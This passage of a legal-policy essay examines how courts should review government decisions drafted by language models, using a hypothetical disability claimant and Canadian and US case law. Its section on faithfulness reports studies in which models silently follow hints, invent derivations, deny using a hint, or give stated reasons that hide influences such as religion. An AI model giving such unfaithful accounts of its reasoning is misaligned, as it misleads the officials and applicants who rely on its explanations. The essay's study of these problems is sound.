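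The ruling is weaker authority for cases involving language models than it looks. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that the immigration department describes Chinook as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from its case system and neither uses AI to decide nor recommends outcomes. A model that recommends refusing Baker and drafts the letter does far more than assemble input. Justice Brown also relied on earlier rulings that visa applicants have no unqualified right to enter Canada and can therefore expect only a low level of procedural fairness. A disability claimant who meets the statutory criteria has a right to the benefit, and might reasonably expect more procedural fairness.

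### Later Canadian decisions

In *AI and accountability*, Karas (2026) still calls *Haghshenas* the leading authority. Judges who follow it generally put the burden on the applicant. Karas and Asadi recount that the applicant in *Raja* (2023) lost because he had no evidence that Chinook made the officer overlook anything. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the court wanted "clear evidence" that the tool had made a decision unfair or unreasonable, according to Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI*.

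The main qualification to this view came ten weeks after *Haghshenas*, in the Federal Court's *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work as a tour guide and planned to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. She applied to study for a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management in Canada. The officer refused in three stock sentences, one of which called the course redundant given her earlier studies and employment. Justice Sébastien Grammond set the refusal aside. The notes suggested to him that the officer had picked out a few facts, ticked boxes to generate reasons, and missed the point of the application. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but he wrote that if such a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable.

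This is a real concession because it makes the tool's effect on the officer legally relevant. In practice it has mattered little, since applicants who win usually win on the reasons alone. For example, in the Federal Court case *Ilyas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), Imran Ilyas, an educator from Pakistan, suspected that no human had refused his visa, partly because three entries in his file bore the same time, 4:47:48 pm. The judge found no evidence that Chinook had decided alone, but set the refusal aside because the officer had called the purpose of the trip "insufficiently substantiated" without explaining why. The government's lawyers suggested a plausible reason at the hearing, but the judge refused to consider it because the officer had never given it. The court also refused to consider lawyers' substitute reasons in *Bista* (2026), according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal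 Court remits case*.

Two 2026 rulings deal with invented authorities, a familiar fault of language models. In one, on 3 November, a Federal Court judge sent back a decision to strip a man of refugee status over a Hungarian conviction for harassing his former partner. The tribunal had to decide whether criminal harassment is a serious crime. It quoted a Federal Court ruling on the question, but no such ruling exists. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that nobody raised AI in the case. The man's lawyer blames carelessness, and the tribunal says it tells members not to use AI in their decisions. The judge said it was "completely unclear" how the quotation had arisen, but he did not need to know this to send the decision back, which is how supporters of the view think review should work.

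In the other ruling, the court looked further into how the decision was made. In April the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in a dispute with a Montreal health authority. The award cited three court cases that do not exist and a fake academic article, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. The judge treated this as a problem of delegation, since the parties had appointed the arbitrator to decide and he had let a machine do it. He accepted that clerks and colleagues may help with drafting, as long as the appointed person makes the decision. In Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, Paul Daly concludes from the judgment that when a decision shows signs of generative AI, a court may be justified in lifting the secrecy that normally protects deliberations and asking how the decision-maker used the model, including what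 prompts he typed. Because the case concerned a private arbitration, it is only persuasive authority for government decisions, but it suggests what the Canadian equivalent of the *Morgan* exception might look like.

### What it would mean for Baker

On this view, if Baker's letter describes the evidence accurately and says that he could do seated work, the court asks only whether a reasonable official could refuse him on that basis. An output that nobody signed is not a decision, so it does not matter that another run, phrasing or version might have produced an approval, just as it would not matter that the official changed his mind before signing.

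Adams's approval is different because an official signed it. The view can allow a judge to compare that approval with Baker's letter, and it would conflict with the American rule on unexplained inconsistency if it did not. In *Westar* and *Grayscale*, the D.C. Circuit compared agency orders and the reasons given for them without asking how staff had drafted either. A supporter of the view can accept both cases and say that Baker may point to Adams and that the agency must then answer from the reasons it gave, but that the court still should not examine the software. On this version, the agency cannot rely on run-to-run variation either, because a different output from the model is not a reason for refusing anyone.

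### Opposite decisions on the same file

The amended view still has trouble with a simpler case. Suppose a clerk ran Baker's file twice, producing a persuasive approval and then a persuasive refusal, and the official saw only the refusal. The approval was never signed, so it can't serve as a signed comparator. Yet a rule about treating like cases alike should cover this case if it covers any, because both runs used the same file.

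The Canadian cases contain a hint of the same idea. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman argued that near-identical refusals for her and her relatives proved that Chinook had decided them all. According to Mondaq, the judge answered that the family had relied on the same documents and that "it would be more problematic if the reasons" had differed. The judge, who followed *Haghshenas*, was thus willing to treat unexplained differences as a warning sign, at least in signed decisions.

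Supporters reply that review for rationality has always allowed more than one lawful answer. Two conscientious officials might disagree about a borderline claim, and a court would uphold either decision. That is true, but courts allow this room out of respect for an official's judgment, so the reply works only if the official made up his own mind rather than merely signing whichever draft arrived.

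### Reasons that cost nothing to write

Courts use reasons partly as evidence that somebody thought about the case. In the Federal Court's *Sharifi Kalangestani v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), an officer refused a visa to a 17-year-old who wanted to spend a month with his parents and his sick brother. The officer claimed in the notes to have weighed "the factors" but mentioned only his lack of family outside Canada, and government counsel conceded that the wording was probably boilerplate. The judge set the refusal aside, saying it was inappropriate for an officer to misstate the analysis supposedly done.

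A language model would not have made that mistake. It could have listed four factors, mentioned the boy's two properties in Iran and his job as a café shift manager, and explained why neither was enough. Justice Grammond thought the officer could have justified, "perhaps in one sentence", calling Khosravi's course redundant. A model can easily write that sentence, whether or not the officer has read the study plan. The applicants in these cases won because the written reasons were bad, and better-written reasons would remove the evidence they relied on without improving the thinking behind the decisions.

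Some officials may welcome this view. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* quotes an agency's general counsel as wanting rules that are merely "good enough". Jones and Ünel warn that a staff member who asks a model to justify a proposal may be unable to confirm that the answer reflects how the model arrived at the proposal.

Daly, however, thinks generative AI could help officials give fuller and clearer reasons than they would alone, though he warns that a lazy official might let it decide. Specific reasons are also easier to attack. Baker's lawyer can more easily contest a letter that misdescribes Baker's scan than one that gives only "insufficiently substantiated" as the reason. This answers the objection for mistakes of fact, but not for close cases where the facts are right. In those cases a model can write a sound letter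 for either result, so the court learns nothing from the soundness of the one it sees.

### Officials who follow the draft

Much therefore depends on whether officials make up their own minds, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked volunteers to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially if they saw it before forming a view. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. People followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually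 wary of algorithms.

Neither study tested letters drafted by a language model, which may be more persuasive than a prediction alone. The Dutch results help supporters of the view, because courts have let officials rely on human advisers since the stockyard cases. The other study is less favorable to them, because wrong advice did the most harm when people saw it before looking at the case themselves. An official who works the quickest way, by reading the draft before the file, is in the same position.

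A Canadian refusal from February 2026 shows how this could go wrong. The immigration department turned down Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, saying that her job did not match the work experience she had claimed. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the Toronto Star, the department's AI tool had invented that experience, which included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. The letter carried a notice that an officer had verified all generated content. This is one case, and supporters can fairly say that any judge could have seen the error in the letter. But the case makes it hard to keep presuming that officers check the text, because this one apparently did not.

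Agencies can make an official's agreement with a model more meaningful. Jones and Ünel suggest that an agency is in a stronger position if a model sets out three options with the arguments for each and a person chooses among them than if the model proposes one option and the agency adopts it without further explanation. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, proposes that courts examine a model more closely the more substantive its work is, so that a search tool would get little scrutiny and a system that drafts the rule would get much more.

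Most supporters would resist that second proposal and point to the exception for bad faith or visible signs of misuse, but a fluent and accurate letter shows no such signs. Karas notes that applicants must prove how a tool affected their case, although they often cannot get the information they need. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a judge declined to order the release of Chinook's working notes. Judges came to presume that officials had considered the file at a time when somebody in the office had to read it before anyone could write convincing reasons, but a model can now write those reasons for an official who has not opened the file.

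## The view that agencies must justify their reliance on the tool

If a convincing letter no longer shows that an official read the file, a court could ask why the agency trusted the software that wrote it. Ascher and Lewis, of the regulatory policy group Governing for Impact, argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that American law already requires agencies to answer this question. Agencies have long used mathematical models to forecast things like air pollution and electricity demand. Courts expect agencies to explain a model's assumptions and methods, and to defend any part that someone challenges. Ascher and Lewis apply the same duty to language models. An agency that relies on one must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the outputs and why it considers them reliable. In their view, signing the output of an error-prone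 tool without that explanation would be arbitrary and capricious.

They connect this duty to the factors in *State Farm*. A language model can process only a limited amount of text, so it may miss an important part of a long record. It may also invent a fact that contradicts the evidence, or accept a mistaken premise in its instructions. The D.C. Circuit has said that an agency may breach its duty to consider public comments if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries of them. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. Baker could make a similar complaint if a summary of his file left out the ten-minute limit.

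Ascher and Lewis also think officials must do some of the reasoning themselves, however good the tool is. They mainly criticize a 2025 plan proposed by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a human to review each AI-generated proposal, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave open how it applies to more modest uses of AI, which would include Baker's refusal.

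### How courts have reviewed computer models

The best-known statement of the duty comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants, but let plants burning low-sulphur coal remove a smaller share of it than other plants. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted one strict percentage for every plant. The EPA relied on a computer model of the electricity industry. The model forecast that national emissions would be about 20.6 million tons in 1995 under either rule, and that the EPA's rule would cost less.

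The judges had some sympathy with the complaint that this model was unreliable, noting that the results of such models "can change drastically" if someone adjusts a key assumption even slightly. But they upheld the EPA's use of it because the agency had met its duty to give a "complete analytic defense" of its model and answer each objection. The EPA had published its assumptions, invited comments and rerun the model with higher oil prices and fewer nuclear plants. In that rerun the strict option came out ahead, but only by 100,000 tons and at an extra cost of $1.8 billion. The court listed several safeguards, including public exposure of the assumptions and data, admission of uncertainty, and final responsibility resting with "the agency rather than the computer".

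Agencies usually won when their models were challenged in court. McGarity and Wagner's *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (2003) surveyed about thirty years of challenges to EPA models and found that courts typically deferred to the agency when experts disagreed. A challenger who said only that a model could be more accurate tended to lose. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the D.C. Circuit said it could reverse only if a model was so oversimplified that the agency's conclusions from it were unreasonable. In *Eagle-Picher Industries v. EPA* (1985), it upheld a scoring system for hazardous waste sites that took little account of the peculiarities of mining sites. The EPA had shown that it knew the system's limits and used it only for preliminary sorting. In 2002 the same court upheld the use of a model that predicted bankruptcies, although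 the challengers said it was outdated and had an error rate of 15 percent.

Agencies lost mainly when a model didn't fit the thing they applied it to. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the EPA had used a gas dispersion model to predict airborne levels of MDI, an industrial chemical. The manufacturers showed that MDI is solid at room temperature, and the court found no rational relationship between the model and the chemical. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum Co. v. EPA* (1998), the agency had used a test that simulates a municipal landfill to set a standard for waste that went only to a dedicated site with different chemistry. The D.C. Circuit said an agency need not justify a model separately for every chemical, but must provide a full analytical defence once someone challenges it. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2001), the court sent back a forecast of falling electricity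 use because the available evidence suggested the opposite and the EPA had not explained why it still trusted the model.

The most demanding decision was *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986). The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reviewed a model of how smoke spreads from two power plants on the shore of Lake Erie. The EPA had relied on the model to allow a 400 percent increase in emissions without testing the model at either site, and the court held that this was arbitrary. On rehearing, the judges added that agencies need not validate every model at every site. They based their close scrutiny on the legislative history of the Clean Air Act, so it may not apply to other statutes. McGarity and Wagner call the case "arguably aberrational".

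These decisions support Ascher and Lewis's view that the duty exists, but they also show how much a challenger must show first. If Baker argued only that language models make mistakes, his argument would resemble those of the companies that lost. He would do better with evidence that the agency's model tends to refuse claimants whose doctors write "approximately", because the agency would then have to show that the model was still suitable for those files. The chemical manufacturers could produce that sort of evidence because they knew their own product, but Baker has no access to the agency's model. If the model only put his file in a slow queue, he might not be able to challenge it at all, because, as McGarity and Wagner note, courts have not traditionally reviewed models that agencies use internally to set priorities.

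### Whether an agency can validate a language model

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese compares general-purpose language models to taxi drivers who have a confident opinion on everything. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its national ozone standard, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. He argues that the EPA could not lawfully adopt 60 on that basis alone. It would need evidence on ozone's health effects, a comparison with other limits (including the current one) and reasons for its choice. He says that a language model predicts plausible words and has not compared what would happen under different limits. The agency also could not validate the answer from the model's track record, because the EPA sets basically one national standard per pollutant.

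Coglianese thinks an agency may rely on a tool for repeated tasks if it can show that the tool performs well, and that deliberately refusing to use a tool proven better than humans would almost certainly be arbitrary. But the agency must validate the tool for the task it actually performs. DOGE staff asked a language model which Veterans Affairs contracts did not directly support patient care, and treated the contracts it flagged as candidates for cancellation, including some for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says".

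His distinction helps agencies that decide benefit claims. A disability office decides the same kind of question thousands of times, so it can compare a model's recommendations with past decisions or with the views of experienced officials. The ozone objection therefore doesn't rule out using a model for Baker's claim, but an agency that could easily have tested its model will find it hard to explain why it did not.

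Testing has limits too. *Machine Rulemaking* accepts that an agency could often satisfy arbitrary-and-capricious review with what it calls second-order evidence, meaning evidence about a model's design, training and testing rather than about why the model gave a particular answer. But a carefully built model can still behave badly. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool after years of work because it had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and the engineers could not guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways. An agency might likewise give a model data on every factor the statute requires without knowing whether the model gives nearly all the weight to two of them.

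The Note therefore proposes that some duties continue after an agency starts using a model. The agency would report each year on error rates and strange results, and the public could challenge its decision to keep using the model. In the Note's example, the reports would reveal that a benefits model had begun to delay only claimants called Daniel. An ordinary language model would not start doing this by itself, but it might after a supplier's update or a change of instructions. Tests run before such a change are therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves afterward.

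### Whether written reasons match what drove the answer

A well-tested model might still give Baker a false reason for a correct refusal. Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* sets three conditions for an agency's model. Its decisions should fit the evidence. Its explanations should be detailed enough for a person or another model to replicate the result, at least in theory. They should also be faithful, meaning that they describe how the model actually reached its answer. Ping derives this last condition from *Chenery*, under which an agency generally cannot defend a decision with reasons supplied afterwards.

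Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, could provide such explanations. Ping thinks this technique is too immature to solve the problem. The steps are generated text, though they can look like a record of the model's reasoning, and researchers have tested whether they reveal what affected the answer.

A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark favoring a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but its written steps never mention it, the steps are unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which this happened frequently. In the 2025 work, models often invented a derivation for the suggested answer, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model used the hint but its text stated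 that there was none. *Lie to Me* (2026), however, reports earlier work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that the steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a test closer to Baker's situation. They had seven models, all released in 2025, decide whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students. They made two versions of each file that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's name or religion, and looked for pairs in which the decision changed. They counted a factor as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the changed pairs.

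In one loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 applications in versions that differed only in the applicant's religious affiliation. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair with identical debts and income, it described the debts as an insurmountable problem when refusing the loan, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed them when approving it. In the hiring test, several models had hidden preferences, mostly of about three to five percentage points, for women or for applicants with names associated with Black Americans.

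The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the changed decisions may have been run-to-run variation. In those cases, religion played no part and the models had nothing to mention. The models also cited many of the other factors tested, often enough that the researchers excluded those factors. But the loan pair looks very like Adams and Baker. A judge who read either explanation alone would probably find it reasonable.

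Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking a different question. They reasoned that if an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether two patients with slightly different symptoms had heart disease. Five other models tried to predict the second answer from the first, with and without the explanation. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

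gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 85 percent with them, the gain would be 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The figure was about 7 percent for the most advanced models.

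GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. Asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, it chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An agency that applied a principle this selectively would have the same legal problem as the mine safety commission in *Noranda*, which cited a rule only when it wanted to refuse relief.

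Mayne and colleagues' test is particularly useful because it comes close to checking whether the model treats like cases alike. If the reason in Baker's letter is that he can do seated work despite the ten-minute limit, a reader would expect the model to recommend refusing Adams too. The model recommended approving Adams, so the stated reason does not fully explain the result. However, the test used short profiles with yes-or-no answers, and explanations of long medical files could be more or less faithful.

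### Whether an unfaithful explanation is unlawful

Ping treats an unfaithful explanation as a kind of after-the-fact justification, which is only partly right. A model may settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasons for it, which researchers call performative reasoning. But the agency acts when the official signs, and by then the reasons are already in the draft. The rule in *Chenery* concerns the agency's own grounds, so if the official read Baker's file and genuinely adopted the reason in the letter, it probably doesn't matter how the model arrived at that reason.

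It matters more if the official just followed the recommendation. The letter then gives a ground on which nobody acted, but *Chenery* requires an agency to disclose the grounds on which it acted. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice also risks a finding that its reason was "contrived", the Supreme Court's word in the census case. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) similarly compares the situation to pretext, since in both cases the stated reason may differ from the real one.

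*Department of Commerce v. New York* is a difficult precedent for Baker, though. The challengers in that case had evidence that the Secretary's stated reason was not the real one. The Court also said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency may have had other, unstated reasons. An official who trusts a bad explanation has no concealed purpose. The precedent would fit much better if the official had decided to refuse Baker and then told the model to write a justification. The instructions to the model would be good evidence of that.

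If the hidden influence was something like religion or a name, Baker has a simpler argument. The Regulatory Review points out that an agency that relies on a recommendation also relies on any improper factor behind it, which *State Farm* forbids. The agency could not easily blame the model either. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes a May 2026 ruling on cancelled humanities grants in which the court treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own, because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. Baker would still struggle to prove the claim, because a difference of 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications shows that a model has a tendency, but not that the tendency decided any particular application.

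### Equations, experts and language models

The comparison with computer models has an obvious weakness, because the internal numbers of a language model do not correspond to real-world factors in any way that a judge could check. *Machine Rulemaking* illustrates the difference with *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), in which a court reviewed a forecast of the beluga whale population in Cook Inlet. The forecast had variables for factors such as growth rates and deaths from killer whales, so a judge who did not follow the statistics could still ask whether each assumption was sensible. With a language model, judges might end up hearing experts argue over which optimisation algorithm the engineers should have used.

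However, courts accept human judgment that they can't inspect. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court let an agency rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts when specialists disagreed. Some scholars discussed in the Note, including Coglianese, conclude that the law has never required courts to look inside the decision-maker's mind, whether human or artificial. The Regulatory Review replies that courts tolerate hidden human reasoning because they have no alternative, whereas agencies can choose not to use AI. Human officials also take an oath, and whistleblower laws protect them if they speak up.

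A language model is harder to inspect than a set of equations, but it is easier to test than an expert in one respect. An agency can run the same file through the model a hundred times, or change one phrase and see whether the answer changes. It cannot do this with a doctor, who would remember the file. The computer-model cases also depended less on the equations than on whether the model suited its task, which an agency can test without understanding the model's internal workings. The analogy therefore supports validation fairly well, but it is a weaker argument for explaining every assumption, because nobody can yet provide that explanation for a language model.

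Judges might also owe agencies less deference on AI tools than they gave them on environmental forecasts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court told courts to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. *Machine Rulemaking* doubts that this covers every use of AI. The Food and Drug Administration's knowledge of drugs does not make it an expert in machine learning. If a benefits agency uses a model to find the date of a claimant's last medical appointment, the correct answer is in the file, so there is no scientific uncertainty to justify deference.

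Many agencies know little about how their models were built. The Regulatory Review reports that more than half of the agencies in a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, mainly bought generative AI instead of developing it. Commercial licences often keep the training data secret. A contributor to Notice & Comment argues that the law requires at least some information on training, and that the federal rules for buying commercial products make this information hard to get. An agency can still test a model it bought, but it has to take the supplier's word for much of what testing doesn't show.

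### Rules and individual decisions

Nearly all of this writing is about rulemaking, where an agency sets a general standard. Individual decisions differ in ways that affect both sides of the argument. When the EPA proposes a rule, it publishes the supporting model and anyone can comment. McGarity and Wagner found that agencies that lost had almost always given vague answers to well-supported criticism. Baker has no comment period and may not know that the agency used a model, so his case lacks the public exposure that reassured the judges in *Sierra Club*. If anything, this strengthens the case for making the agency explain itself when he asks.

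But no agency could fully defend its model in writing for each of a million claims. An agency could more practically defend the model once for a class of claims and then answer specific objections, much as the court in *Columbia Falls* expected for individual chemicals. It could do this by adopting the model through a public rule, as in the Note's Social Security example. An agency that merely buys chatbot licences for its staff may never defend the model at all.

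Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest that courts examine the use of AI more closely when the statute leaves the agency many value judgments, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. In Baker's case, the fairly detailed disability criteria favour lighter review, but the decision could determine whether he has an income, which favours closer review.

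A validation study may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the agency shows that its model agrees with experienced officials in 95 percent of files. Baker's file could still be among the other 5 percent. And if his file is borderline, either answer would be lawful, so a reviewer who checks only for errors could mark the model correct every time, even if it approved the file in half of its runs and refused it in the other half. To defend treating Adams and Baker differently, the agency would need a separate test of how often the model gives the same answer to like cases.

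## The view that AI should be compared with inconsistent human officials

Supporters of this view argue that a model's inconsistency should count against an agency only if it is worse than that of the officials who would otherwise do the work. Suppose an agency tests its model on pairs of like cases and the recommendations differ in 5 percent of the pairs. Two officials given the same pairs might differ more often. Supporters argue that officials have always treated like cases differently and that courts have largely tolerated it, so a model that varies less would bring the law closer to its ideal of treating like cases alike.

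In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai made the legal version of this argument. They treat human decision-making as a kind of algorithm, and in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) they call it "already highly complex, inscrutable, prone to bias, and too often unaccountable." Officials get tired, forget things and can keep only a handful of variables in mind. So an agency need not show that its software is perfect, but it does need clear goals and up-to-date data. It must also check that the software improves on the status quo, which requires having measured how its officials perform.

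*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) applies the idea to government agencies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he says a system is like a lottery when the result depends on which judge is assigned. His main example is Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions. The strictest judges jailed many low-risk defendants. If they had jailed the riskiest defendants first, they could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people. In the Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), Sunstein explains that the algorithm does better partly because it is "not at all noisy".

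That is true of a formula that always gives the same defendant the same score, but not of a language model. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but warns that people will misuse algorithms if they neglect technical points like this. For language models, the claim has to be that they are less noisy than people, and testing it requires measuring the noise in both.

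### How much human decision-makers differ

The best-known evidence of inconsistency among human officials comes from US asylum claims, which are decided by asylum officers or by immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. They compared grant rates within the same office for applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, a Colombian had a 5 percent chance of winning before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68 percent. They concluded that the most important moment in a case is often when a clerk randomly assigns it to an officer or judge.

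The gaps persisted. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by the nonprofit research group Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), examined decisions from the six years to 2016. The typical applicant was in a court where the grant rates of the most and least generous judges differed by 56 percentage points. In Newark, the six judges' grant rates ranged from 1.4 to 84.3 percent.

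Disability claims are closer to Baker's situation. A claimant who loses at the first stages can have a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges in the Social Security Administration. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) used a statistical model of these judges' decisions from 2007 to 2015, holding constant many characteristics of the claimants, judges and offices. It estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between a generous judge (at the 95th percentile) and a strict one (at the 5th). Agency officials said this was unsurprising given the complexity of the cases and the judges' discretion. FEDweek's *Audit Finds Wide Range of Performance by ALJs* (2017) describes an earlier audit that found judges who allowed anywhere from 8.6 to 99.7 percent of claims, but that audit looked only at 24 judges with extreme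 records, so the 46-point estimate, which leaves out the extremes, is more informative.

Krent and Morris found the same kind of inconsistency among the federal judges and magistrates who review disability decisions, so going to court doesn't remove the problem. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration scholar, responded to the asylum findings by arguing that we must sometimes learn to live with unequal justice, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

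### What random assignment can show

A judge who seems strict might have received weaker cases. GAO's *Asylum* (2016) estimated gaps of 47 and 57 percentage points between immigration judges for two types of claim, but the auditors could not control for the merits because the government's database did not record them. Random assignment avoids this problem. TRAC compares it to a drug trial, because if a clerk assigns cases by chance and each judge hears enough of them, every judge receives an equivalent mix, and the strength of the cases cannot explain the gap.

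But nobody sees two judges decide the same file. Suppose two judges each grant half their cases. They might agree on every file or on none, and their grant rates would look the same. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out what the rates do reveal. If one judge grants a share *p* of cases and another a share *q*, the share on which they would disagree lies between

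|*p* − *q*| and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

The two Miami judges, with grant rates of 5 and 88 percent, would disagree on between 83 and 93 percent of cases. For the two judges who each grant half, the range is 0 to 100 percent. Fischman applied the method to 2,593 Chinese asylum claims in New York in 2003, where judges' grant rates ran from 2 to 89 percent. He found that two judges picked at random would have disagreed on between 29 and 52 percent of the cases.

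These figures don't show which judge was right. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. Appointing a third judge who is always right would make the court less consistent but more accurate. He also shows that if judges never err, the share of cases with no single right answer must be at least as large as the gap between the highest and lowest grant rates. For the New York court that would be about 87 percent. This is hard to believe, so some of the judges were probably making mistakes.

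The figures also don't measure how often one judge would decide the same file differently on another day, which is the closest human equivalent of run-to-run variation. Fischman assumes for simplicity that each judge would always decide a given file the same way.

### Attempts to make officials more consistent

If agencies could easily make their officials more consistent, the model should have to beat the improved officials. Social Security has tried for decades. In 1978 it introduced a grid that combines a claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity, and often dictates the result. Fischman notes that the agency justified the grid partly as a way to reduce inconsistency. By 2016 it was spending at least $11 million a year on five types of quality review of judges' decisions. The gap between judges narrowed by 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, and officials credited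 the reviews and better training. But in 2016 the agency cut back two of the five reviews because it needed the staff for delayed claims. According to GAO, as of January 2026 it still published no measure of how consistent the judges' decisions were.

In 2006 the Attorney General ordered a review of disparities in the immigration courts. The review led to more training, mentoring and supervision. The gaps narrowed for a few years, then grew by an average of 27 percent in the 16 courts that TRAC followed. In Boston the gap rose from 11.5 to 37.5 points. TRAC suspects that pressure to clear the backlog contributed, though it found no definite link. Appeals did not solve the problem either, because they cover a small and skewed sample of cases, according to research by David Hausman described in Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (2015).

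Judges in the same court can also become more uniform by refusing almost everyone. Immigration judges refused 94 percent of asylum claims in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The Trump administration had fired many judges and appointed others, and only 43 percent of those deciding asylum cases in the 2026 fiscal year had served before it took office. EOIR (2026), the office that runs these courts, describes its judges as committed to hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly". The national grant rate that June was 5.5 percent, and by Fischman's formula, two judges who each grant that share of claims can disagree on at most 11 percent of them. This would be much more consistent than New York in 2003, but it is not evidence that the judges are refusing the right people. A model that recommended refusing nearly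 every disability claim would do equally well on a test of consistency.

### Whether human differences follow patterns

One reply is that human and machine inconsistency are different problems. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) reports on tests in which several models were given the same legal tasks many times. It argues that human inconsistency tends to follow identifiable patterns with physical or psychological causes, whereas a model's is random. If so, adding a model would give an agency a new kind of inconsistency to manage on top of the old one. Patterns do have practical advantages, since a lawyer who knows that a judge refuses most claims can prepare for it, and a supervisor can retrain an official who is always too strict.

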